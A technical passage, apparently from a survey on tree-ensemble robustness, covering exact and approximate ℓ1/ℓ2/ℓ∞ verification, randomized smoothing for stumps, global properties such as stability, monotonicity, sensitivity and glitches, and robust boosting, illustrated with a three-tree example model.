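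An ℓ∞ certificate also holds for ℓ1 and ℓ2 at the same radius, because the largest single change never exceeds the Euclidean length or the sum of the absolute changes. An exact ℓ∞ verifier therefore certifies every radius below 0.10 here in all three distances. With more features, the ℓ∞ radius can understate the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii by much more. If flipping the prediction requires the same change in each of 100 features, the flip is 10 times as far away in ℓ2 as in ℓ∞, and 100 times as far in ℓ1.

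For ℓ1 budgets between 0.10 and 0.15, treating the features separately gives too low a bound on the score. With a budget of 0.12, an attacker can lower x1 to 0.45 or x2 to 0.40, but not both. Grouping by feature, as Andriushchenko and Hein do for ℓ∞, adds the worst value of each group, −0.2 and −0.3, to give a bound of −0.5, while the lowest score within the budget is 0.1.

A model that is robust in ℓ∞ may also be vulnerable to larger ℓ1 perturbations, because an attacker can concentrate the whole change in a single feature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, tested a breast-cancer model trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Its robust error was 10.94% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 but 99.27% at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0, which is large enough to move one scaled feature across its whole range.

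### Packing changes into one budget

The table shows how hard exact verification is for each kind of model, as Wang and colleagues summarised it in 2020.

| Model | ℓ∞ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 and ℓ2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| Many one-split trees | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Many deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

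One tree stays easy because the verifier only has to measure how far each leaf box is from the input, in whichever distance applies.

For stumps, the difficulty comes from the knapsack problem, which asks whether some selection of items reaches a given total value without exceeding a weight limit. Wang and colleagues turn each item into a feature with one stump. Crossing the stump's threshold lowers the score by the item's value and uses up budget equal to its weight. The weight is the distance to the threshold in ℓ1 and the squared distance in ℓ2, where squared distances add up across features. An exact verifier that was fast on every stump ensemble would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly. This difficulty disappears in ℓ∞, where features share no budget, and in ℓ0, where all items weigh the same and the attacker can take the most valuable ones.

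*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) studies ensembles in which thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than twice the attack radius apart, so an attacker can use each feature against only one tree. The three-tree model qualifies for radii below 0.05, because its two thresholds for x1 are 0.10 apart. Exact verification of such ensembles takes polynomial time in ℓ∞ but remains NP-hard for other norms. The knapsack construction already meets this spacing condition, since each of its features appears in only one stump.

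### Spending the budget in small steps

Knapsack problems are manageable when the weights are small whole numbers, because a program can then work through every possible budget. Wang and colleagues do the same for stumps. They divide the budget into steps, process the features one at a time, and record the lowest score reachable with each budget by changing only the features processed so far. For each new feature, they try every way of splitting the budget between it and the earlier features.

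Here is the result for the three-tree model in ℓ1, with steps of 0.05.

| Budget | Lowest score from x1 alone | Lowest score from x1 and x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.15 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The last entry comes from allocating 0.05 to x1 and 0.10 to x2. With a budget of 0.10, the program compares two options. Allocating the whole budget to x2 gives 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and allocating budget to x1 gives −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1.

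Real thresholds rarely lie on the grid, so the method rounds each feature's change down to a whole number of steps. This favours the attacker by up to one step per changed feature, so the computed score is never above the true minimum. With steps of 0.04, the change of 0.05 counts as one step and the change of 0.10 counts as two. The program then finds a flip at a budget of 0.12 and certifies only smaller radii, although the true radius is 0.15. Smaller steps tighten the bound but take longer. For ℓ2, the steps must divide the squared budget. The two changes then count as 0.0025 and 0.01, which sum to 0.0125 and give a distance of 0.112.

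On five robustly trained models with 20 stumps each, the ℓ1 robust error from this method was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact value, and the method ran 40 to 120 times faster than the integer program. Two of these tests say little about the shared budget, however. For breast-cancer and diabetes, the ℓ1 error equals the ℓ∞ error at the same radius, so an ℓ∞ verifier would have certified the same points. (For MNIST 2 vs. 6, the paper reports an error of 9.64% in ℓ1 and 8.63% in ℓ∞ at radius 0.3. One of the figures must be wrong if both describe the same model, because the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ1 ball.)

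### Deeper trees

For full trees, Wang and colleagues adapted the multi-level method of Chen and colleagues, which merges small groups of trees and adds up the groups' lowest scores. In ℓ∞, it is enough to check that every pair of leaf boxes overlaps and that each box overlaps the perturbation set. In ℓ1, this check can accept combinations of leaves that no allowed perturbation reaches. For example, with a budget of 0.12, the regions x1 ≤ 0.45 and x2 ≤ 0.40 are each within reach and overlap, but their intersection is 0.15 away. The adapted method therefore measures the distance from the input to each joint box and discards the box if that distance exceeds the budget.

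(Anyone copying the published pseudocode should swap the two results of this last check. As printed, it keeps the boxes outside the ball and discards those inside.)

The method checks distance only within a group, so when it adds up the groups' bounds, each group is allowed the whole budget. If trees 1 and 2 form one group and tree 3 another, the bound at 0.12 is −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, and the method fails to certify the point. It certifies only radii below 0.10, no more than an ℓ∞ verifier would. Merging all three trees gives the exact answer, but merging every tree is rarely possible in a large model.

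In tests on five ensembles of 20 trees, the ℓ1 robust error matched the exact error on four datasets and was 0.2 percentage points too high on the fifth. The method merged up to nine trees at a time, nearly half the ensemble. Boosted models with hundreds of trees would have many more groups, each with its own full budget.

The integer program gives exact ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii for full trees if only its objective is changed. In the three-tree model, minimising 0.05(1 + p1 − p2) + 0.10p3 gives the ℓ1 radius of 0.15. Replacing 0.05 and 0.10 with their squares gives 0.0125, the squared ℓ2 radius.

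### Replacing the worst case with noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the packing problem. It adds independent noise to each feature, so a program can again handle the features one by one. The shared budget matters only in the formula that converts the vote share into a radius. In 2022, Horváth and colleagues used this independence to compute the vote share of a stump ensemble exactly. Their method works as follows for the three-tree model at (0.50, 0.50), with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1.

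1. Add up the stumps that test the same feature. Trees 1 and 2 form one group and tree 3 forms the other.
2. Compute how often each group gives each output. The noisy x1 is at most 0.45 with probability 0.309 and above 0.55 with probability 0.309, so the first group outputs −0.2 with probability 0.617 and 0.9 with probability 0.383. The second outputs −0.3 with probability 0.159 and 0.3 with probability 0.841.
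3. Combine the groups by adding their outputs and multiplying their probabilities. The score is −0.5 with probability 0.098, 0.1 with probability 0.519, 0.6 with probability 0.061 and 1.2 with probability 0.322.
4. Add up the probabilities of the positive scores. The vote share for class +1 is p = 0.902.
5. Convert the share to an ℓ2 radius, σΦ⁻¹(p) = 0.1 × 1.29 = 0.129.

This can exceed the original model's 0.112 because it belongs to the majority vote.

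The number of possible scores in step 3 would grow exponentially with the number of features. Horváth and colleagues therefore round every leaf value to one of about 100 levels. Many combinations then give the same total, so the program stores one probability per total instead of one per combination. The certificate is exact for the model with rounded leaves, so the rounded model is the one to deploy. Certifying about 2,000 MNIST images with over 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds in single precision.

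Rounding too coarsely can ruin a model while increasing its average certified radius, a common summary figure. On the breast-cancer dataset, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 20.7 with two levels and 0.6 with 10,000. But the two-level model put every patient in the same class, so its certified accuracy was 65% at every reported radius. Because a constant prediction is perfectly robust, average radius should be reported together with accuracy.

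### What the large gains consist of

The table compares the certified accuracy (%) of Horváth and colleagues' boosted stumps with Wang and colleagues' 2020 results.

| Dataset | Distance and radius | Accuracy, Wang | Certified, Wang | Accuracy, Horváth | Certified, Horváth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | ℓ2, 0.8 | 86.3 | 23.0 | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | ℓ2, 0.8 | 95.6 | 63.4 | 99.2 | 96.3 |
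| Fashion-MNIST shoes | ℓ2, 0.4 | 85.5 | 50.5 | 91.0 | 84.5 |
| breast-cancer | ℓ2, 0.7 | 91.2 | 60.6 | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | ℓ1, 1.0 | 92.3 | 66.5 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| diabetes | ℓ1, 0.05 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 77.9 | 72.1 |

(For Fashion-MNIST, the 2022 paper quotes its predecessor's results as 75.5 and 51.5. The table uses the error rates that Wang and colleagues published.)

The two teams trained different stumps, and their certificates apply to different kinds of classifier, so the jump from 23.0% to 89.6% does not mean that smoothing certifies four times as many points of the same model. Looseness in the dynamic program's bound probably explains little of the gap, since the bound came very close to the exact answer in the ℓ1 tests, although those tests used smaller radii.

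Training explains much more. When Horváth and colleagues fitted stumps to clean MNIST data and then smoothed them with σ = 0.25, accuracy at telling 2 from 6 was 51.9%, about what a model gets by always giving the same answer. Stumps trained to account for the noise reached 96.3%. Someone who adds noise to a finished boosted model therefore can't expect results like those in the table.

In ℓ1, the trained stumps can be useless without the noise. With uniform noise of up to 2 in each direction, every threshold for MNIST 2 vs. 6 was below −1 or above 1.9, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Without noise, all images fall on the same side of every threshold and get the same score, so a team that certified the model with noise but deployed the stumps without it would have a classifier that gives every image the same label. With noise, bright pixels cross a high threshold more often than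 dark ones, and the vote uses that difference to tell the digits apart.

### Changing categories and numbers together

A change of category has no natural size, so the usual limit is on the number of features, k, that can change. For stumps, Wang and colleagues verify robustness under this ℓ0 limit exactly. They find the largest drop in score that each feature can cause and subtract the k largest drops from the current score. At (0.50, 0.50), x1 can cause a drop of 1.1 and x2 a drop of 0.6, so the score is still 0.1 after the worst single change.

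In the same five models as before, letting one feature take any value gave a robust error of 4.50% for MNIST 1 vs. 5, 26.43% for MNIST 2 vs. 6, 95.62% for breast-cancer and 100% for diabetes. The breast-cancer and diabetes tables have so few columns that one unlimited change is often enough to flip the prediction.

This method works for a categorical feature if the verifier treats it as one feature with one output per category. When a model uses one-hot columns, the verifier can first add up the outputs of the stumps on those columns for each valid category.

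Horváth and colleagues combine a limit of k category changes with an ℓ2 radius for the numerical features. They add no noise to the categories. They compute the score distribution as before, shift it towards the other class by the k largest drops in score that category changes can cause, and recompute the vote share.

Suppose the three-tree model gains a fourth tree that adds 0.04 for employed applicants and subtracts 0.04 for unemployed ones. For an employed applicant at (0.50, 0.50), losing the job lowers every possible score by 0.08. The smallest positive score falls from 0.14 to 0.06, so p stays at 0.902. The joint certificate therefore covers this change together with any numerical change below 0.129. If the tree adds or subtracts 0.2 instead, the score of 0.3 falls to −0.1. The share for class +1 drops to 0.383, so the vote flips without any numerical change.

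Smoothing is unnecessary for stumps when the changes to numerical features are bounded in ℓ∞ norm. The attacker chooses the numerical and categorical changes independently, so the exact minimum score is the lowest score over the numerical box minus the k largest score drops from changing categories.

Horváth and colleagues tested joint certificates on the Adult dataset, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the Credit dataset, used to predict the risk of default. The table gives balanced certified accuracy, the average of the two classes' certified accuracies, in percent. The ℓ2 radii are in standard deviations.

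| Categories changed | Adult, radius 0 | Adult, 0.25 | Adult, 1.0 | Credit, radius 0 | Credit, 0.25 | Credit, 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 48.7 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 57.1 |
| 1 | 66.0 | 61.7 | 34.3 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 37.1 |
| 2 | 51.4 | 46.2 | 21.5 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 36.7 | 31.4 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 4.4 |

Each additional category change lowers the score by 11 to 15 percentage points on Adult and 16 to 23 on Credit, even when the numerical features stay fixed. A model that always predicts the same class would score 50% in every cell, so any lower score is worse than a constant prediction on this measure. After one change, the score on Credit is barely above 50%, and not reliably, since it averaged 48.2% over five splits into training and test data.

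The categorical features do help against purely numerical changes, because the attacker can't change them. At a radius of 1.0 on Adult, the model that uses both kinds of feature keeps 48.7% if no category changes, while a model with only numerical features keeps 14.5%.

### Which trees allow an exact vote

The exact computation multiplies probabilities, so the groups must be independent. For a single tree of any depth, the program finds each leaf's probability by multiplying the probabilities that each noisy feature lies within the leaf's interval. The published formula has Φ⁻¹ where it needs Φ. In the merged version of the three-tree model, the two leaves for class −1 have a total probability of 0.098, which again gives p = 0.902. The method also works for several deeper trees if no feature appears in more than one of them.

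Ordinary boosting can use the same feature in many trees. If two trees both test x1, their outputs depend on the same noisy value, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong distribution. One could merge the trees that share features, but in most boosted models this would mean merging nearly all of them.

Horváth and colleagues consider this restriction of little practical relevance, arguing that deeper trees had proved far more sensitive to ℓp changes than stumps. The evidence for this is thin. In the 2020 ℓ2 experiments, robustly trained tree ensembles did have higher robust errors than stumps, for instance 93.56% against 76.98% on MNIST 2 vs. 6. But these ensembles had only three to five trees, and the image models were trained on 1,000 images each, so the higher errors may be due more to the small models than to depth.

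### Sampling for the remaining models

For full boosted ensembles, smoothing has to estimate the vote from random samples. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) stresses that the method works with any unmodified classifier, but *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls slow prediction and certification its main weakness.

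Sampling caps the ℓ2 radius, and the cap rises only slowly with the number of samples n. Even if all n samples vote for the same class, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the class's true share of votes is at least 0.001^(1/n). Horváth and colleagues certified the same stumps for MNIST 1 vs. 5 with and without sampling, using σ = 0.5. The last three columns give certified accuracy in percent.

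| Samples per image | Largest provable radius | At radius 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 85.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 86.9 | 75.0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 0 |
| exact computation | no cap | 87.5 | 79.0 | 65.3 |

Below the cap, 100,000 samples lose less than a percentage point. In ℓ1 the difference is small throughout, and even at a radius of 3.5 sampling certifies 74.6% and the exact method 75.1%. The ℓ1 radius, 2λ(p − 1/2), is linear in p, whereas the ℓ2 radius depends on Φ⁻¹(p), which rises more and more steeply as p approaches 1. Sampling is therefore a reasonable substitute for the exact method in ℓ1 and at moderate ℓ2 radii.

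No direct successor to the exact method for tree ensembles seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Related work has concentrated on neural networks, and only some of it can carry over to trees. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes tighter confidence intervals for the class votes, which should be usable with trees too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) avoids much of the sampling by replacing the network with a linear approximation around the input, and reports nearly ten times faster certification on image data. For a boosted tree model, this approximation is constant at almost every input, so it would miss every threshold that the noise can cross.

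*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies sampled smoothing to network traffic data but certifies a language model, using XGBoost only to generate attacks. With 200 samples per input, accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, which the paper takes as a sign that the bound is conservative. Part of the gap arises, as the paper notes, because the attack figure covers only inputs the model first classified correctly, while certified accuracy counts all inputs. The attacks also used an ℓ∞ budget, while the certificates used an ℓ2 radius of the same numerical value. The certified figure is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy in ℓ2 and the attack figure an upper bound in ℓ∞, so they do not bracket a single value.

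## Guarantees over all inputs: stability, monotonicity, sensitivity and glitches

Each certificate described so far covers only the area around one input. A *global property* concerns all inputs, or all pairs of inputs, so a single proof applies wherever the model is used. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, argue for such properties in spam and malware detection, where the inputs a model receives in use often differ from the test data.

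### Why no two-class model is robust everywhere

The most obvious global property is that no change within ε ever flips a prediction. This holds only in trivial cases, where the model always makes the same prediction or the inputs lie on a grid whose steps are larger than ε. Otherwise, the class must change somewhere on the line between two inputs of opposite classes, and a change within ε can flip inputs near that point. A smaller ε shrinks the region of such inputs but never removes it. If both features of the three-tree model run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 can flip inputs covering 6.8% of the square, and a change of 0.01 can still flip 3.4%.

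One solution is to let the model abstain. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this for any classifier. The method computes a part of the input space where no permitted change alters the prediction, keeps the predictions there and returns "no reliable prediction" elsewhere. Two inputs within ε of each other then never get opposite classes. With an exact computation, the three-tree model would abstain on 6.8% of the square at ε = 0.02. An attacker can still push some inputs into the region where the model abstains, so someone has to handle those cases.

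The other way is to ask for less than a constant class.

### Four properties, checked by hand

*Stability* limits how much one feature can do. A feature is stable with constant c if

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c

for every pair of inputs that differ only in that feature. In the three-tree model, moving x1 takes the sum of trees 1 and 2 from −0.2 to 0.9 and back, so the smallest valid c for x1 is 1.1. For x2 it is 0.6. Chen, Liao and colleagues describe c as a Lipschitz constant for the ℓ0 distance. It is finite for every tree ensemble because any difference in a feature, however tiny, counts as a distance of 1. Once c is known, it also gives certificates: no value of the feature can flip a prediction whose margin exceeds c.

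The score F is *monotonically increasing* in a feature if raising that feature, with the others fixed, never lowers F. The three-tree model is increasing in x2 but not in x1. If a malware detector's score is increasing in every feature that padding can raise, padding a file can't help its author evade detection. But a monotone score can still jump by any amount at a single threshold.

*Sensitivity* concerns features that should not decide the outcome by themselves, such as sex or race. A model is sensitive to a set of features if it assigns different classes to two inputs that differ only in those features. The features may change by any amount, though some definitions limit the change. Verifiers often count a pair of inputs only if the model is confident about both. With x2 = 0.40, moving x1 from 0.50 to 0.60 takes the score from 0.6 to −0.5. With x1 = 0.30, lowering x2 takes it from 0.1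 to −0.5. The model is therefore sensitive to each feature, but only to x1 if both scores must be at least 0.3 away from zero.

A *glitch* occurs when the score rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, as one feature increases over a short interval. With x2 = 0.40, the score goes from −0.5 to 0.6 and back to −0.5 as x1 increases past 0.45 and then 0.55. In the loan example, the lender refuses a 50-year-old who earns $80,000, approves a 55-year-old with the same income and refuses a 60-year-old. Chandra and colleagues define the magnitude of a glitch as the smaller of the two score changes divided by the distance between the first and last inputs. Here both changes are 1.1 and those inputs are slightly more than 0.10 apart, so the magnitude is just under 11.

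### Boost, find a counterexample, repair

XGBoost can enforce monotonicity by constraining the leaf values on either side of each split, but this technique doesn't extend to other properties. Chen, Liao and colleagues developed a more general method called booster-fixer training.

1. The booster, XGBoost, adds one tree to the model.
2. An integer program searches for two inputs that violate the property. It resembles the program of Kantchelian and colleagues, but neither input is given in advance, so it has two sets of yes-or-no variables. Further constraints make the inputs agree on the features that must stay fixed. If the program has no solution, the property holds for all inputs, and the booster adds the next tree.
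3. If the program finds a pair, the fixer turns it into a constraint on the leaf values that the two inputs reach.
4. The fixer retrains a smoothed copy of the model for one pass over the data, then moves the leaf values to the nearest ones that satisfy every constraint collected so far. The solver checks the result again.

Suppose the three-tree model has to be increasing in x1. The solver may return the points (0.50, 0.50) and (0.60, 0.50), with scores of 1.2 and 0.1. Only tree 2 sends them to different leaves, so its left leaf value must not exceed its right. The nearest values to the current 0.4 and −0.7 that satisfy this constraint are −0.15 for both leaves. Without retraining, the score is then −1.05 or −0.45 for x1 ≤ 0.45, and 0.05 or 0.65 above it, so the model is increasing in both features.

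The repair changes the class of two of the six regions. It also reduces r* at (0.50, 0.50) from 0.10 to 0.05, because lowering x1 to 0.45 is now enough to flip the prediction. A model can therefore gain a global property and become less robust around a particular input.

The fixer can also change thresholds and tests, so the final model may not consist of trees. Chen, Liao and colleagues call it a logic ensemble, a list of rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its tests hold. A tree is the special case with one rule per leaf. The method fails if the constraints contradict each other, but it produced a model with the required properties in all 15 reported experiments.

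### What the properties cost

The three datasets contained 4,000 websites (half of which secretly mined cryptocurrency in visitors' browsers), 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 links posted on Twitter. Besides stability and monotonicity, Chen, Liao and colleagues trained models to satisfy three properties of their own. Two of these concern *low-cost features*, which an attacker can easily set to almost any value.

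- High confidence means that changing low-cost features can't turn a detection with a probability of at least 98% into a miss. For the Twitter data, the attacker may change only one such feature.
- Redundancy means that an attacker has to change low-cost features from at least two groups to evade such a detection.
- Small neighbourhood limits the score change when every feature moves by at most a set fraction of its standard deviation.

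To judge costs, they examined 6,125 offers of Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, and those with longer names cost $298. They therefore treated name length as a low-cost feature only for names of five or more characters.

The table gives the share of malicious cases detected and the false-positive rate, both in percent.

| Model | Mining websites | Twitter accounts | Twitter links |
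| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost, no property | 100 / 0.3 | 87.0 / 2.3 | 99.0 / 1.5 |
| XGBoost, built-in monotonicity | 99.8 / 0.3 | 86.7 / 2.7 | 99.4 / 1.7 |
| Monotonicity | 100 / 0.3 | 83.2 / 3.2 | 96.3 / 3.5 |
| Stability | 100 / 0.3 | 86.0 / 2.1 | 92.9 / 3.3 |
| High confidence | 100 / 0.3 | 86.1 / 2.6 | 97.6 / 5.4 |
| Redundancy | not specified | 85.5 / 3.2 | not specified |
| Small neighbourhood | 100 / 0.3 | 83.9 / 2.5 | 97.1 / 2.8 |
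| All specified properties | 100 / 3.2 | 81.6 / 2.4 | not reported |

On the links, enforcing a single property raised the false-positive rate to about two to four times its original value, which matters if most links are harmless. For monotonicity alone, XGBoost's built-in constraint did better than the general method on both Twitter datasets, so the general method is more useful for the other properties. The high-confidence model caught 97.6% of malicious links, compared with 79.9% for a model of the same size that ignored the low-cost features.

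These models were small, with at most ten boosting rounds and trees of depth 5. The median training time was 25 minutes for the websites, 29 hours for the accounts and three days for the links, compared with one minute for ordinary XGBoost.

No baseline model could be shown to be stable. The solver found counterexamples for every XGBoost and linear model, and attacks found them for every neural network except one, whose status remained unknown. Several booster-fixer models became stable even though they were trained for a different property.

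This result depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every leaf value by ten leaves all predictions unchanged and divides c by ten, so any XGBoost model with a decision threshold of zero can meet any positive constant. For the mining websites, the constant was 0.1 for each of seven features. Changing the features one at a time can turn any input into any other, so no two scores can differ by more than 0.7. A model that predicts both classes therefore never scores above 0.7, a probability of about 67%. The stable model also passed the high-confidence test, but only because its confidence never reaches 98%.

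For the Twitter data, the constant c was 8. A score change of 8 can take the predicted probability from 98% to 2%, and the stable account model did fail the high-confidence test. Tightening c to 2 lowered detection from 86.0% to 83.3% and raised false positives from 2.1% to 2.9%. The share of correctly classified test points whose margin exceeds c would be more informative, because rescaling the model doesn't affect it.

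### Searching for sensitive pairs

In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) study how to find one sensitive pair. Their conference slides, *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, give the example of two 25-year-old men who differ only in their spending, 55,000 and 50,000, and get opposite, confident loan decisions. According to *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, they proved that the problem is NP-hard and solved it by translating the trees into linear constraints on yes-or-no variables.

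Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) switched to an integer program in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*. They report results for ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, and they prove that the problem is NP-hard even for trees with a single split.

Local ℓ∞ verification is easy for such trees because the verifier only needs the lowest possible total, which it finds one feature at a time. Sensitivity is harder to verify. Suppose the sensitive features can add anything from −s to +s to the score. They can change the class only if the other features contribute a total between −s and +s. The verifier therefore has to decide whether some choice of one value per feature gives a total in that interval, much as in subset-sum, a standard NP-complete problem. With x2 as the sensitive feature in the three-tree model, s is 0.3. The other two trees can total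 −0.2 or 0.9, and −0.2 lies in the interval, so changing x2 can change the class.

### Counting sensitive regions

Finding one sensitive pair does not show whether such pairs are rare or common. In May 2026, *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* introduced XCount, a tool that estimates how many regions of the input space are sensitive. The regions are the grid cells formed by the split thresholds of the trees. A cell is sensitive if crossing at most d thresholds of the sensitive features leads to a cell whose score differs by more than a gap G.

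For each permitted pair of settings for the sensitive features, XCount removes the branches that the pair rules out and represents the score difference as a decision diagram, a compact graph of all the remaining cases. The same cell can appear for several pairs, so XCount uses random samples to estimate the number of distinct cells across all pairs. With the parameters used in the experiments, the estimate has at least a 90% probability of being within 10% of the true count.

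The paper gives the example of a regulator who allows sensitivity on at most 1% of the input space. If XCount estimates 0.8%, the true share is at most 0.8/0.9 = 0.89% at that confidence, and the model passes. An estimate of 0.95% would be inconclusive, because the true share could be as high as 1.06%.

These percentages are shares of cells, not of people or volume. In the three-tree model, the strip between x1 = 0.45 and 0.55 contains a third of the cells but only a tenth of the square's area. A cell can also be sensitive without a change of class. With x1 as the sensitive feature, d = 1 and G = 1, all six cells are sensitive because every crossing changes the score by 1.1, but the class changes only in the three cells with x2 ≤ 0.40.

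XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory each. The best alternative, an exact counter for logical formulas, solved 721. The models had 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. XCount solved fewer than half of the cases with more than 400 distinct thresholds. A malware detector with 500 trees of 64 leaves each can have up to 31,500 distinct thresholds, so XCount probably still can't handle such models.

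In another experiment, on the Adult income data, stronger L1 regularization reduced the number of sensitive cells while accuracy hardly changed. The paper presents this as a sign that the count detects overfitting. But L1 regularization shrinks the leaf values, so fewer score differences exceed a fixed gap of 0.5 even if the same decisions remain sensitive. Counting changes of class instead would distinguish this shrinkage from a drop in the number of sensitive decisions.

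### Glitches

Chandra and colleagues prove that a model with Lipschitz constant L has no glitch of magnitude above L/2. Let D be the distance between the two outer inputs. The middle input is at most D/2 from one of them, so the score changes by at most LD/2 between those two inputs. Dividing this change by D gives the bound of L/2.

A soft version of the three-tree model reaches this limit. With ramps of width 0.1, the score rises by 1.1 between x1 = 0.40 and 0.50 and falls by the same amount between 0.50 and 0.60. Its slope in x1 is at most 11, and the glitch has a magnitude of 1.1/0.20 = 5.5. The original model's infinite L doesn't by itself imply a glitch, since tree 3 alone also has an infinite L but its output never falls.

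A glitch needs at least two thresholds on the same feature. These can belong to the same tree, contrary to the paper's claim, since merging the three-tree model into a single tree preserves its glitch. Deciding whether a glitch above a given magnitude exists is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The proof uses two copies of a depth-3 tree for each clause of a 3-SAT formula, which checks whether the clause is satisfied. A new feature switches on the first copies when it is low, the second copies when it is high, and neither in between. This adds one test to each tree, increasing its depth to 4. If some assignment satisfies all m clauses, raising the new feature with the other features set to that assignment takes the score from m to 0 and back to m. Otherwise, the score never reaches m.

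Chandra and colleagues search for glitches with an integer program that describes three unknown inputs and requires the class to change and then change back across them. They report that their tool, Vikriti, handles most models, with up to 1,000 trees, depth 8 and hundreds of features, in about 1.5 hours. The two models with 1,000 trees had depths of only 4 and 5, and those of depth 8 had at most 302 trees. All 15 models contained glitches, but the search for the largest glitch ran out of time after 5,000 seconds on five of them.

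Glitches were usually much rarer than ordinary robustness violations. Around the test points where a local verifier had found 258 violations, Vikriti found 34 glitches. For one model with 1,000 trees, the verifier found 2,352 violations and Vikriti found no glitches. Robust training reduced the magnitude of the largest glitch from 0.112 to 0.022 on the diabetes data, but only from 0.12 to 0.11 on ijcnn1.

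One XGBoost model estimates whether a breast tumour is malignant, partly from a feature that measures the concave points on the outlines of cells. Higher values of this feature usually indicate a higher risk. With all other features fixed, raising it from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539 changed the predicted probability of malignancy from 80% to 29% and then back up to 71%. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

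No patient could have exactly these values, because the input includes a standard error of −0.6 and a standard error can't be negative. But if all the model's thresholds for the standard error are positive, any positive value below the lowest threshold gives the same three predictions. It is harder to tell whether a patient could have the remaining combination of values.

### Do regions without data matter?

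The breast-cancer case illustrates the main objection to global properties, which is that they treat all inputs alike, including those that never occur. Varshney and colleagues observe that earlier methods often found sensitive pairs far from the training data, which limits the pairs' practical value. They therefore search only for pairs close to the data. Training a model to satisfy a global property can also lower its accuracy unnecessarily, by correcting its behavior on inputs that never occur.

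Chen, Liao and colleagues reply that an attacker can choose inputs unlike anything in the test set. Suppose the lender in the three-tree example has hardly any past applicants aged 50 to 58 who earn $80,000 or less. The glitch would barely affect an average over the data, but a 60-year-old who discovers it can gain approval by claiming to be 57.

This reply is convincing for inputs that an attacker can produce, but not for negative standard errors or debt totals that contradict their components. For security, the search should exclude impossible inputs but keep improbable ones. In a fairness audit without an adversary, pairs that resemble real applicants are better evidence of harm, so restricting the search to inputs near the data makes more sense.

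The objection also matters only when a property fails, because a proof over all inputs covers the realistic ones. A search limited to inputs near the data can miss a violation just outside that region. An auditor can therefore start with the unrestricted search and add constraints only if it returns an impossible counterexample.

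## Training boosted trees that are easier to certify

A verifier may certify few test points because the model is fragile or because the verifier's bound is loose. A fragile model has to be retrained, but a loose bound calls for a better verifier or a model built so that the simple bound is exact.

Exact verification suggests that ordinary boosted trees are fragile on the diabetes data. At ε = 0.05, Andriushchenko and Hein found that the tree-by-tree bound gave an error of 61.7%. The model misclassified 22.7% of the test points, and permitted changes could flip another 32.5%. The remaining 6.5% were robust points that the bound failed to certify, so even a perfect verifier would leave an error of 55.2%. By contrast, the three-tree model is robust at (0.50, 0.50) with ε = 0.08, but the bound is too loose to certify it.

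Sometimes neither remedy helps, because no classifier can be both correct and robust at every point in the dataset for the chosen ε. If two points with different labels are at most 2ε apart, the input halfway between them lies in both perturbation sets. The model can give that input only one class, so it must be wrong or fragile at one or both of the points. Counting such pairs, with each point used at most once, gives a lower bound on any classifier's robust error on that dataset.

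### One boosting step, three ways

Suppose the next tree is a single split on x2 with the same leaf values as tree 3, −0.3 on the left and +0.3 on the right. The training points at x2 = 0.20 and 0.38 belong to class −1, and those at 0.42 and 0.70 to class +1. The model so far gives all four points a score of 0, and ε is 0.05.

Ordinary boosting splits at 0.40 and classifies every point correctly. Under the exponential loss, each correct point has a loss of exp(−0.3) = 0.74, for a total of 2.96. But the two middle points are 0.02 from the threshold. A permitted change can push each across the threshold, where its loss is exp(0.3) = 1.35, so the worst-case total is 4.18.

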